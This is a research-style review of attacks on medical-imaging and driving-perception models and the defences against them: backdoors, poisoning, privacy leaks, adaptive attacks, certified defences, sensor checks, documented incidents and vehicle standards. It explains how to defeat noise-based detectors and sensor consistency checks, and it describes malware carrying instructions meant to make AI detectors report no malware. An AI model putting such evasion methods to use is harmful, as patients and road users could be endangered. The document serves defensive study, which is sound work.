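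It also has a drawback when every hospital is honest, because it discounts whichever one sends the most unusual changes. In a heart-disease dataset, this was the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the training data. The other hospitals may most need data from one with unusual patients.

Malkani's attacks aimed to degrade the model generally, for example with wrong labels or random changes. A backdoor is probably harder to stop, because it needs smaller changes that look more normal. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can design their changes to get past robust rules, although most federated backdoors fade unless the attacker keeps taking part regularly.

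### Suppliers and safeguards

Both industries depend on outside data and models. Carmakers buy labels and use public datasets, and developers in both sectors adapt pretrained networks. Some backdoors in these networks survive when a developer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. Abtahi and colleagues project that one poisoned medical foundation model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. They consider insiders the most likely attackers, since radiology technicians and data analysts handle training data as part of their jobs.

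Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed a dataset since its supplier signed it, but not that it was clean at the time. Checking for wrong labels can't settle whether someone tampered with the data either, because up to 30% of the labels in a dataset can be wrong by accident.

Tools for finding and removing backdoors have gaps too. Han and colleagues could not remove the backdoor they had planted by pruning the network without badly reducing its accuracy, and two well-known detection methods don't apply to lane detectors because these have no classes. Even in theory, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. If one hospital's "L" marker happened to appear mostly on healthy patients' scans, a model could learn the same false rule without an attacker.

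One defence guarantees a minimum number of images that an attacker must add to change an answer. The developer divides the training images among, say, 50 models and takes a majority vote. Each added image reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 40 to 10, the attacker has to change 15 votes to force a tie, so 14 added images can't alter the answer. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which is a serious drawback where scans are scarce.

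### What a model can reveal about patients

Models can also leak information about their training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a given scan was in the training set. This works because models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on. In a simple version, the attacker guesses that the scan was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. The attacker already has the scan, so the harm comes from what membership reveals, for example that the patient was in a study of a rare disease.

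Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training data itself. Early versions produced images typical of a class, not copies of real ones. Researchers have since recovered individual training examples from neural networks, but one method assumes that the attacker has all the other examples, and another needs the model's parameters. These results don't establish how much of a scan an outsider could recover from a diagnostic product that returns only a label. Participants in federated learning are better placed to attempt reconstruction because they receive the model's parameters.

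Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak. A training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

This ε limits privacy loss and is unrelated to the ε that limits pixel changes. An attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that a patient was in the data can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain of it. That maximum is 73% for ε = 1 but over 99.9% for ε = 8, so ε = 8 guarantees very little privacy.

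Developers make training differentially private by limiting each patient's influence on the model and adding random noise, which usually lowers accuracy. How much accuracy falls depends on the privacy parameter ε and the number of patients. A standard method for publishing a single average of a value between 0 and 1 with ε = 1 adds noise of about 1/n for n patients, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 patients but 0.02 for 50. Training a model requires noise at many steps, so accuracy falls further, probably most for rare diseases.

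Differential privacy limits each patient's influence on the model, so it also limits the effect of one poisoned scan. One scan can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, but for k scans that limit rises to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and the 47 altered images in Tamang's experiment, it exceeds 10²⁰, so the guarantee is useless against even that small backdoor.

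## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

A defence may stop every published attack and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. A serious test therefore includes adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

Defences have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences. Most designers of those 13 defences had tested them against adaptive attacks, but the attacks they used were too weak.

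Many defences fail because they hide the gradient without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model processes the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, then use it to push pixels across a rounding boundary. Researchers have bypassed several published defences with this method.

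Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) tested an AI agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' own code. AI models have improved so much since then that current ones would probably break far more.

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Each makes the model less accurate, requires more computation, or does both.

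### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts it to give the right answers on the altered images. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation.

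The model also usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images. If it has to give the same answer for every image within ε of the original, it can't rely on any feature that a change of ε could erase. This is a particular worry in medicine, where the first signs of a disease may be faint.

Balli and colleagues trained a CT model that predicts how confidently a person would spot a faint object, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images. The success rate of a slow attack that searches for the smallest effective change fell from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when they also trained the model to resist attacks on its estimate of the object's location. The model's performance on its normal task did not change significantly. Retraining on attacked images prepared in advance had brought no improvement, so training has to include new attacks generated as the model changes.

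The 7% may be too low. The slow attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should eventually succeed on almost every one, yet it succeeded only half the time on the undefended model. A much simpler one-step attack succeeded up to 75% of the time. When a strong attack does worse than a weak one, something is often blocking its gradient. The team had to convert the model's single confidence value into four classes to run the attack, and that conversion may be the cause.

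The one-step attack almost never worked on the retrained model when the changes were small, but it succeeded about 60% of the time when they were ten times larger. The images were of a plastic test object, so the study can't show whether this training makes a model worse at finding faint disease.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit changes the output. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any alteration shorter than

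R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The guarantee works because a small alteration shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies that produce each answer can't change much.

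Take σ = 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker who spread an alteration of length 0.64 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image could change each value by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017, which is less than half a grey level. Changing every value by one grey level gives a length of 1.5, and a sticker 50 pixels square that changes each value it covers by half the brightness range gives a length of 43, so the guarantee covers neither.

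More noise would extend the guarantee, but σ = 0.5 is already half the brightness range and would probably hide a small lung nodule. Some newer versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the image. Even so, smoothing typically certifies the answers for only some test images.

The guarantee also takes computing time, because the developer has to estimate pA from samples. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.93, which makes R about 0.75. With 1,000 copies, R rises to about 1.2. A hospital can wait for 1,000 runs of a model, but a car that processes 20 frames a second would need 20,000 runs a second for each camera.

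Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling, with software working out every output a network could give for a range of inputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising, but it is slow, hard to apply to large networks and limited to certain mathematical operations.

### Defences against patches

Defences that assume faint changes don't suit patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on pedestrian detection, using 94 patches designed with full access to the detectors. Nine of the defences try to find the patch and remove or smooth it. The table shows the detectors' average precision with these nine defences. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Without a defence, the average was 31.

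| Defence | Average precision under ordinary attacks | Under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | More vulnerable |
| PAD | 76.1 | Relatively robust |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | More vulnerable |
| LGS | 71.6 | More vulnerable |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | More vulnerable |
| SAC | 60.9 | More vulnerable |
| Jedi | 58.9 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 56.7 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | Relatively robust |

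None of the nine defences is a good choice for a car. Four resisted adaptive attacks, but three of those had the lowest scores of the nine. The fourth, PAD, takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 500 metres. PAD also did worse than many of the others on photographs of printed patches, because it misidentified people as patches.

A defence's resistance is more likely to last if evading the defence also weakens the attack. Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, unpredictable detail, and Zmask looks for areas that activate the network abnormally strongly. A patch that avoids these properties loses much of its power. According to Zheng and colleagues, PAD relies instead on a large, complex model whose gradients are hard to exploit, and DIFFender relies on randomness. Attackers have overcome both obstacles before, for example by averaging over many random draws.

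Attackers face a similar trade-off when they make patches look natural. Most defences barely helped against two types of natural-looking patch, but these patches were also weaker attacks. With no defence, average precision was above 70 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous types.

Training on a wider range of patches helps some defences more than others. Retraining raised SAC's score from 4 to 71 against one type of patch that was missing from the new training data, but raised Adyolo's only from 18 to 22.

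The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with certificates. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered. If a cover hides the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in that copy. This works wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like, but the designer must assume a limit on the number and size of patches. If 60 covers are enough for one patch, two patches could require 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations.

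With one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, the certified defences scored 69, compared with 87 for NutNet and 32 for no defence. This comparison favours NutNet because the attack was an ordinary one, while certificates are meant to withstand attackers who adapt. The scores also don't show how many pedestrians the guarantee covers. Both certificates apply only to hiding attacks, although there is better evidence that appearing attacks can affect a real car.

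### Certified forecasts

A trajectory forecast is a set of positions, so its certificate has to be a range instead of a fixed label. The developer adds noise to a road user's past positions many times and takes the median forecast. Suppose an attacker shifts the past positions by a total length r. The new median must then lie between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

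In one test described earlier, the attacker's path differed from the normal one by an average of 0.21 metres over four recorded positions. If the shift was the same at each position, r is 0.42 metres. With σ = 0.2 metres, the limits are about the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The guarantee covers this attack, but it is useful only if nearly all the noisy forecasts agree. If one in 20 already shows the car changing lanes to the left, the guarantee can't rule out a false lane change.

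More noise moves the limits closer to the median, but it also makes the forecasts vary more. Either way, the guarantee is of little use if a sensor attack moves a car's recorded position by several metres.

### Consistency checks

Many attacks affect only one sensor, last only a few frames or produce something physically impossible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe defences that look for each of these signs. Comparing sensors can flag a LiDAR object that the camera doesn't show, and comparing frames can flag a vehicle that appears out of nowhere. A physical check can flag a "car" that doesn't block the laser, so that the LiDAR still measures the road behind it.

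Sahu and colleagues trained a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras at two successive moments. In simulation, it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three attacks. However, it was trained on the same three attacks, so it may have learned to recognise them rather than to spot inconsistency in general. Another detector trained on those attacks reached 98% accuracy. Methods that only looked for unusual images caught the blur attack but missed the faint ghost objects.

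The team assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for two of the three attacks, but the third changes pixels digitally, so it doesn't need such signals.

Nagata and colleagues designed a check against D-SLAMSpoof, their own attack on a car's LiDAR localisation. It compares the LiDAR estimate of the car's movement with one from inertial sensors or wheel rotation:

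D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

If D exceeds a threshold, the car stops using the LiDAR position and uses the other sensors instead, then restarts LiDAR localisation when the attack ends. In simulation, the check detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

The team did not test the check against an attacker who knows its threshold. If the check tolerates a speed difference of 0.1 metres per second, an attacker who stays just below it could shift the estimated position by 0.29 metres in about three seconds, enough for the car to touch the lane line on a local road. Producing such a slow, steady error would take much finer control than D-SLAMSpoof has demonstrated, so the check still makes the attack harder.

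The fallback also works only for a limited time. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high causes a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t², which passes 0.29 metres after about 3.4 seconds. Wheel sensors slow this growth, but an attacker who keeps the laser on may eventually succeed.

A coordinated attack passes a check that compares two sensors if it makes both wrong in the same way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest combining false satellite signals with sound that disturbs the inertial sensor, which would defeat a check that relies on that sensor. Sometimes an attack on one sensor is enough, as when fake LiDAR points line up with a real object in the camera image. These checks are also weak against attacks that use physical objects, because every sensor measures the same real object.

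Sensor fusion alone doesn't guarantee protection, but it can help even with sensors of the same type, if their weaknesses differ. For example, some drone controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not disturb the others.

The car also has to respond when a check fails. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe stop, but then an attacker can stop the car just by making a check fail.

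### A detector for altered X-rays

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a simple test for medical images. It runs the model on an image, adds a little random noise and runs the model again. The noise barely changes the model's output on a normal image, but it often disrupts the coordinated changes in an adversarial one. The test flags the image if the output shifts by more than a threshold. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, it caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

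Their conclusion cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of the method, but they did not try to craft one. Earlier in the paper, they argue more cautiously that it is hard to make an attack that survives noise.

The attacks tested were also unusually easy to detect. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped, which left the image just past the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", where a small disturbance can change the answer back. An attacker who knew about the test would push the image further past the boundary. The researchers also discarded failed attacks. For one chest X-ray model, including them lowered the detection rate to 86%, although missing a failed attack does no harm.

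There is an obvious way to design an adaptive attack. Write η for the random noise. The attacker looks for a change that works on average after the noise is added:

maximise the average over η of L(x + δ + η, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Designers of printed patterns already use the same averaging to cope with changes in distance and light. The test compares the answers before and after adding noise, so it cannot detect an error that stays about the same size.

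A similar defence has already failed. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) also detected attacks by adding noise, and reported catching 99% of them on small photographs, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Five months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presented a way to bypass it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another successful attack. The attack's designers blamed the defence's failure on a common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

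Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but the noise in the X-ray test is far too weak to guarantee much. With σ = 0.03 and the same probabilities as before, R is 0.04. The study's attacks changed each value in the image by up to 0.01. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 0.01 to every value has a length of 3.9, about 100 times R.

None of this proves that an adaptive attack would beat the new detector. The attack might need larger changes to the image, which a radiologist could notice, and that would make the detector useful. But no experiments support the claim that an adaptive attack can't beat it.

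### False alarms

Even a detector that resists adaptive attacks may be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of altered scans, gives a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, and one scan in 100,000 is altered. Among 10 million scans, there are 100 altered ones, and the detector catches 99. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

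or about one in 1,000. With Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average rates, it would be one in 3,200. A hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would get 30 false alarms a day, and one altered scan every 100 days. Staff would soon stop paying attention.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Researchers would need about 300,000 clean scans without a false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low, but the chest X-ray test set had 624 images.

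A car makes many more checks. Sahu and colleagues' detector gave no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.17%, which at 20 checks a second would mean two false alarms a minute. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove isolated errors, but low sun or a dirty lens can affect many frames in succession. In Nagata and colleagues' simulation, 96% of alarms were correct, but that share would fall sharply on ordinary roads because the test course had five attackers along it.

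False alarms matter less if staff can resolve them easily, for example by comparing the suspicious scan with a copy the hospital knows is genuine.

### Signatures, access and hardware

A digital signature can show whether an image has been altered. The scanner calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so the signature no longer matches when someone checks it. This exposes faint changes and painted-out tumours equally well, and knowing how it works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, which makes it far more reliable than any detector discussed here.

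Signatures only help if hospitals use them, though, and in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used them. A signature that covered a patient's identifying details would also become invalid if those details were legitimately removed, as in the English chest X-ray trial, so the scanner would need to sign the pixels separately.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
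| Signed images | Changes made after the scanner signs the image | A compromised scanner, a stolen key, viewing software that shows a false image, a poisoned model |
| Access control and encryption | Outsiders who try to reach scans or models | Insiders with permission, objects and signals on a public road |
| Keeping the model secret | White-box attacks | Transfer attacks, an attacker who steals or copies the model |
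| LiDAR with random timing or pulse fingerprints | Most fake points that depend on matching the sensor's pulses | Flooding with enough pulses, physical objects |
| Radar with random frequency changes | Imitation echoes prepared in advance | Strong jamming, reflective objects |

Cars have no complete equivalent of a signed image. A LiDAR's pulse fingerprint comes closest, but an ordinary camera can't make a similar check, because it records light from sources it doesn't control.

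## Have such attacks been used outside research?

Criminals have fooled predictive models for profit, but two prominent public lists of real attacks include none on a driving system or a diagnostic model. The real-world evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe concern face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. Their introduction mentions cars swerving into oncoming lanes, but researchers caused this in experiments.

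The other list is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by a US non-profit. The July 2026 release has 68 case studies. It classes 50 as exercises, which are mostly demonstrations by security researchers, and 18 as incidents. None of the 68 targets a vehicle or a medical image. The 18 incidents fall into these groups:

| Kind of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
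| Getting past face recognition | 3 | Fake video of a taxpayer's face |
| Getting past a phishing detector | 1 | Altered company logos |
| Corrupting what a model learns | 2 | Mutated copies of ransomware |
| Planting text to mislead an AI malware detector | 1 | A malware prototype |
| Misusing generative AI services | 5 | Stolen accounts |
| Breaches of AI software and servers | 6 | Malicious software packages |

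Only the four incidents in the first two rows are evasion attacks on predictive models, and the aim of all four was fraud. ATLAS is a collection of examples and isn't meant to count attacks, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

### What the attackers did

In the most lucrative case, in Shanghai, two people bought face photographs and identity details on the black market, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed these to the tax office's face recognition service through a virtual camera app. According to MITRE, they collected $77 million with false invoices. Because they had replaced the camera's input, they didn't need to find a weakness in the face recognition model. Swapping a scan between the scanner and the PACS would be a similar attack.

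ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. The figure doesn't show how many attempts worked.

One man did succeed by putting photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences, then wearing the same wig in the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. MITRE reports that he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The face matcher was arguably right, since both pictures showed the same man, and the system's mistake was to accept the forged licence. Both lists nevertheless classify the case as evasion of an AI model.

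The phishing case is the best evidence about attackers' methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and that none had used the optimisation methods common in research. But a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the sample could have missed the most skilled attackers.

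The altered logos got past the model meant to detect imitations of known brands, but MITRE adds that other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. Most of the stop-sign attacks likewise fooled a single model but not the whole system.

The malware cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite are demonstrations by researchers. ATLAS lists two incidents involving malware detection, and neither is impressive. In one, someone uploaded many mutated copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing site, and several security companies began to label the copies as ransomware even though most wouldn't run. Nobody knows who did it or why. In the other, researchers in 2025 found a malware prototype containing instructions for AI detectors to report no malware, but the instructions didn't work on the models they tried.

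Attackers may prefer crude methods because these are good enough, though they could probably use better ones. In one ATLAS exercise, researchers extracted Google's models from its Photos app, including some stored in encrypted form. Carmakers may protect their models better, but an attacker can buy the car and work on it for as long as necessary.

### Traffic cones and robotaxis

Real interference with self-driving cars has been even cruder. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that a man has egged the company's robotaxis about 30 times since it began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he pulls a Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi, surrounds the robotaxi with traffic cones so that it won't move, and throws eggs at it.

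The man's motive is unclear. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, which suggests a grudge. Waymo put its total losses at about $2,000. The district attorney's office thought no crime had taken place because there was no damage, but it is still collecting evidence.

In this attack, the car recognises the cones correctly and stops for them, just as a planner stops for harmless boxes beside its lane, so the perception models aren't fooled. The method is also far more reliable than the published sticker patterns, most of which failed on production cars. Tangermann mentions other protesters who do interfere with perception, but only by using cones to block the cars' cameras.

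Waymo could make its cars more likely to drive around cones placed by pranksters, but this could be dangerous because the cars may also become more likely to drive around cones placed by road crews. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

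A stopped car may be dangerous for its passenger, even if it is mostly harmless for Waymo. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger helpless and in serious danger. A human driver who felt threatened could knock over a cone and leave. Tests that count collisions don't measure this risk, because the danger comes from people outside the car.

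### A car wrapped to defeat surveillance cameras

One recent stunt looks much more like the research. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, wrapped a Toyota Yaris in an AI-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that the camera recorded the Toyota but didn't classify it as a car. Swearingen says he ran about 31 million tests before wrapping the car.

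This was a single public test, and the company that presented the car had not yet released its video. Even if the wrap works reliably, a roadside camera is easier to fool than a driving system. The camera is fixed, has no LiDAR or radar to check its detections against, and sees the wrapped car only briefly. A self-driving car approaching the Yaris from behind would have many chances to detect it and would only need to register that something solid was there.

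The aims also differ, because Swearingen wanted to avoid identification, and a driver who wants privacy still wants other cars to brake for them. But a pattern that hides a car from one camera might partly hide it from another. If such wraps became popular, self-driving cars would regularly encounter adversarial patterns that weren't designed to fool them. Carscoops also describes a clear sticker that makes a number plate unreadable to software but not to people, which should be much less of a problem for other cars.

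### Who would gain, and what else could they do?

An attacker usually has an easier way to get what they want.

| Aim | Attack on a predictive model | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|
| False medical bills | Alter scans to show disease | Bill for care that never took place |
| A staged crash claim | Make a car brake for a phantom | Brake hard in front of it |
| Extortion | Threaten to alter scans | Encrypt the hospital's files |
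| Sabotage of a robotaxi company | Put patterns on road signs | Traffic cones |
| Injury to a chosen person | Hide an obstacle or a tumour | Cut a brake line |

Billing fraud is probably the most plausible motive in medicine. Suppose an insurer pays for a treatment only if an approved model finds disease on the scan. A dishonest clinic already has the scans, so it needn't break into anything, and it can profit from the same trick many times. In the cases known so far, people also fooled models to get money. But the clinic might find it simpler to submit another patient's scan, so altering images becomes worthwhile mainly if the insurer checks for duplicates.

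Crash fraud is a less promising use of such attacks. A fraudster can cause a crash with an ordinary car, and a robotaxi is a poor target because its sensors record what happened.

Encrypting files suits extortion because the hospital can see the damage at once, and the attacker has a key to sell. Altering scans suits it less well, because the attacker first has to convince the hospital that the altered scans exist. However, backups may be less useful than they are against encryption, because the hospital could have backed up the altered versions. Even a false threat could create a lot of work, since a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would have 30,000 to check for a single month.

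Altering a road sign is a poor way to hurt a particular person, because it affects whichever cars pass. Hiding a tumour on a scan can target one patient, but only one who has a tumour, and the harm is slow and uncertain. Cutting a brake line is more direct, although the driver may notice in time.

Attacks on models have two advantages over physical sabotage such as cutting a brake line. They can be harder to detect, because a missed tumour looks like an ordinary mistake, while a mechanic would easily spot the cut line. They may also affect more targets, because a pattern that fools one car may fool every car with the same software. These advantages matter most to an attacker who wants to do widespread damage without getting caught, such as a hostile state. Such an attacker is also more likely to have the skill and patience that the research attacks need. The record consists mostly of petty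 fraud, so it is a poor guide to what a state might do.

### Would anyone notice an attack?

A lack of reports is good evidence only if attacks would usually come to light. Suppose that n attacks take place, and each has an independent probability q that someone recognises it and makes it public. Then

probability of no reports = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 50%, the chance that five attacks would all go unreported is only 3%, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than five. If q is 1%, the chance that 100 attacks would all go unreported is 37%, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%.

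For traffic cones, q is close to 1. For a laser aimed at a robotaxi's LiDAR, it is lower, but perhaps not very low, because an engineer could later compare the LiDAR recording with the camera images. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that automated driving systems tend to record a lot of data. It warns that many driver-assistance systems record much less, and that their makers may not hear of a crash unless the owner tells them.

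The recordings may not show the cause either, because a pattern that exploits a weakness in a model leaves much the same trace as an accidental failure. When a car drives past a ramp closure, a missed detection in the log doesn't show whether someone tampered with the barrier. Investigators would have to examine the barrier, and they have little reason to do so when ordinary faults are common and would explain the failure.

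US crash reports were not designed to answer this question. Companies only have to report certain crashes, which excludes a car that brakes for a phantom and hits nothing, and the Denver incidents if the cars merely stopped. A company must update its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to investigate, and it can ask NHTSA to keep the written account of the crash confidential. NHTSA's outline of the published data includes the road surface, what the car hit and whether police investigated, but no entry for deliberate interference. Consumer Reports also complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the latest version of the rules does too little about companies that under-report. Even if these records contained no proven attack, that would be weak evidence that none had happened.

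Hospitals are probably the least likely to detect an attack, because radiologists and models routinely disagree. A hospital could check a scan's file for signs of tampering, but it would first need a reason to suspect that scan.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against frequent or conspicuous attacks than against rare or subtle ones. If someone were regularly causing robotaxis to crash at one junction, the cluster of crashes would attract attention even if nobody understood the method at first. Attackers are therefore probably not injuring many robotaxi passengers this way. However, a few altered scans spread across many hospitals might go unnoticed.

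Companies may also know of cases that the public doesn't. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Anonymity makes companies more willing to share an embarrassing failure, but outsiders may never learn that an attack took place.

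## How do carmakers and regulators check that perception is secure?

In the European Union, carmakers need an authority's approval, called type approval, before they can sell a new type of vehicle. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Engineers in both places rely on standards that each address a different cause of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. A sticker that keeps a car from recognizing a stop sign is hard to classify under any of these standards, because nothing in the car is broken and nobody has hacked it.

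### Which standard covers the sticker?

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause, sets a safety goal for each, and designs the car to avoid or control hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. ISO 26262 therefore does little to address cases where a model misreads a sign while its chip and code are working as designed.

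ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was written to address this gap. It covers "functional insufficiencies", such as a model's lack of robustness to variations in what its sensors record. Carmakers have to look for the conditions that trigger these weaknesses, test known scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard includes the effects of a car's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, and foreseeable misuse by other road users, so a stop sign with an old poster on it falls within its scope. But it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so it is doubtful whether it covers a sticker designed to fool the model. ISO plans to revise the standard.

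The distinction between posters and attacks makes sense because the methods of ISO 21448 suit accidental failures better than deliberate ones. A carmaker can use traffic statistics to set a limit on accidents per kilometre. Suppose that dirt and posters hide one stop sign in 100,000 from the model, and a fleet passes 50,000 stop signs a day. The fleet then misses one sign every two days on average. If an attacker puts a pattern that fools the model on a sign that 200 of those cars pass in a day, all 200 could miss it, and traffic statistics can't predict how often someone will do this.

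The main binding rule on attacks is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules. A carmaker must have its system for managing cybersecurity certified, renew the certification at least every three years, and assess and treat the risks to each type of vehicle. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the highest risks. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* gives the start dates as 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles in the EU and 1 June 2026 for new types in Great Britain. Carmakers commonly use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to comply, and *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the standard as closely matching the regulation.

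Regulation 155 can be read as either covering or excluding a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't threaten any component. But it also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, which describes a model that misreads altered signs. Carmakers have to consider a list of threats and "any other relevant risk". One listed threat, using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox, closely resembles the sticker because both change what a sensor measures without changing any software. A carmaker should therefore include the sticker in its assessment, though it could argue from the definition of cybersecurity for leaving it out.

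The regulation's listed remedies may not do much against someone who puts a sticker on a sign or aims a laser at a LiDAR, because neither attack requires access to the car or its systems. The remedy for physical tampering is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and for sensor interference it is to secure systems that have remote access. If a listed remedy is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires a different one, but the carmaker has to work out what that should be.

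Two other documents focus more on AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers dangerous behaviour caused by a model's inadequate outputs. It has chapters on training data, testing and monitoring in use, but none devoted to attacks. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a self-driving vehicle but sets no pass marks.

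| Document | Subject | Does it cover a sticker designed to fool the model? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Generally no |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but not well enough | Doubtful, though it covers accidental patterns |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on vehicles | Yes, if the model's weakness counts as a vulnerability |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity as a condition of approval | Probably, as another "relevant risk" |
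| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | It covers the model's error but has no chapter on attackers |
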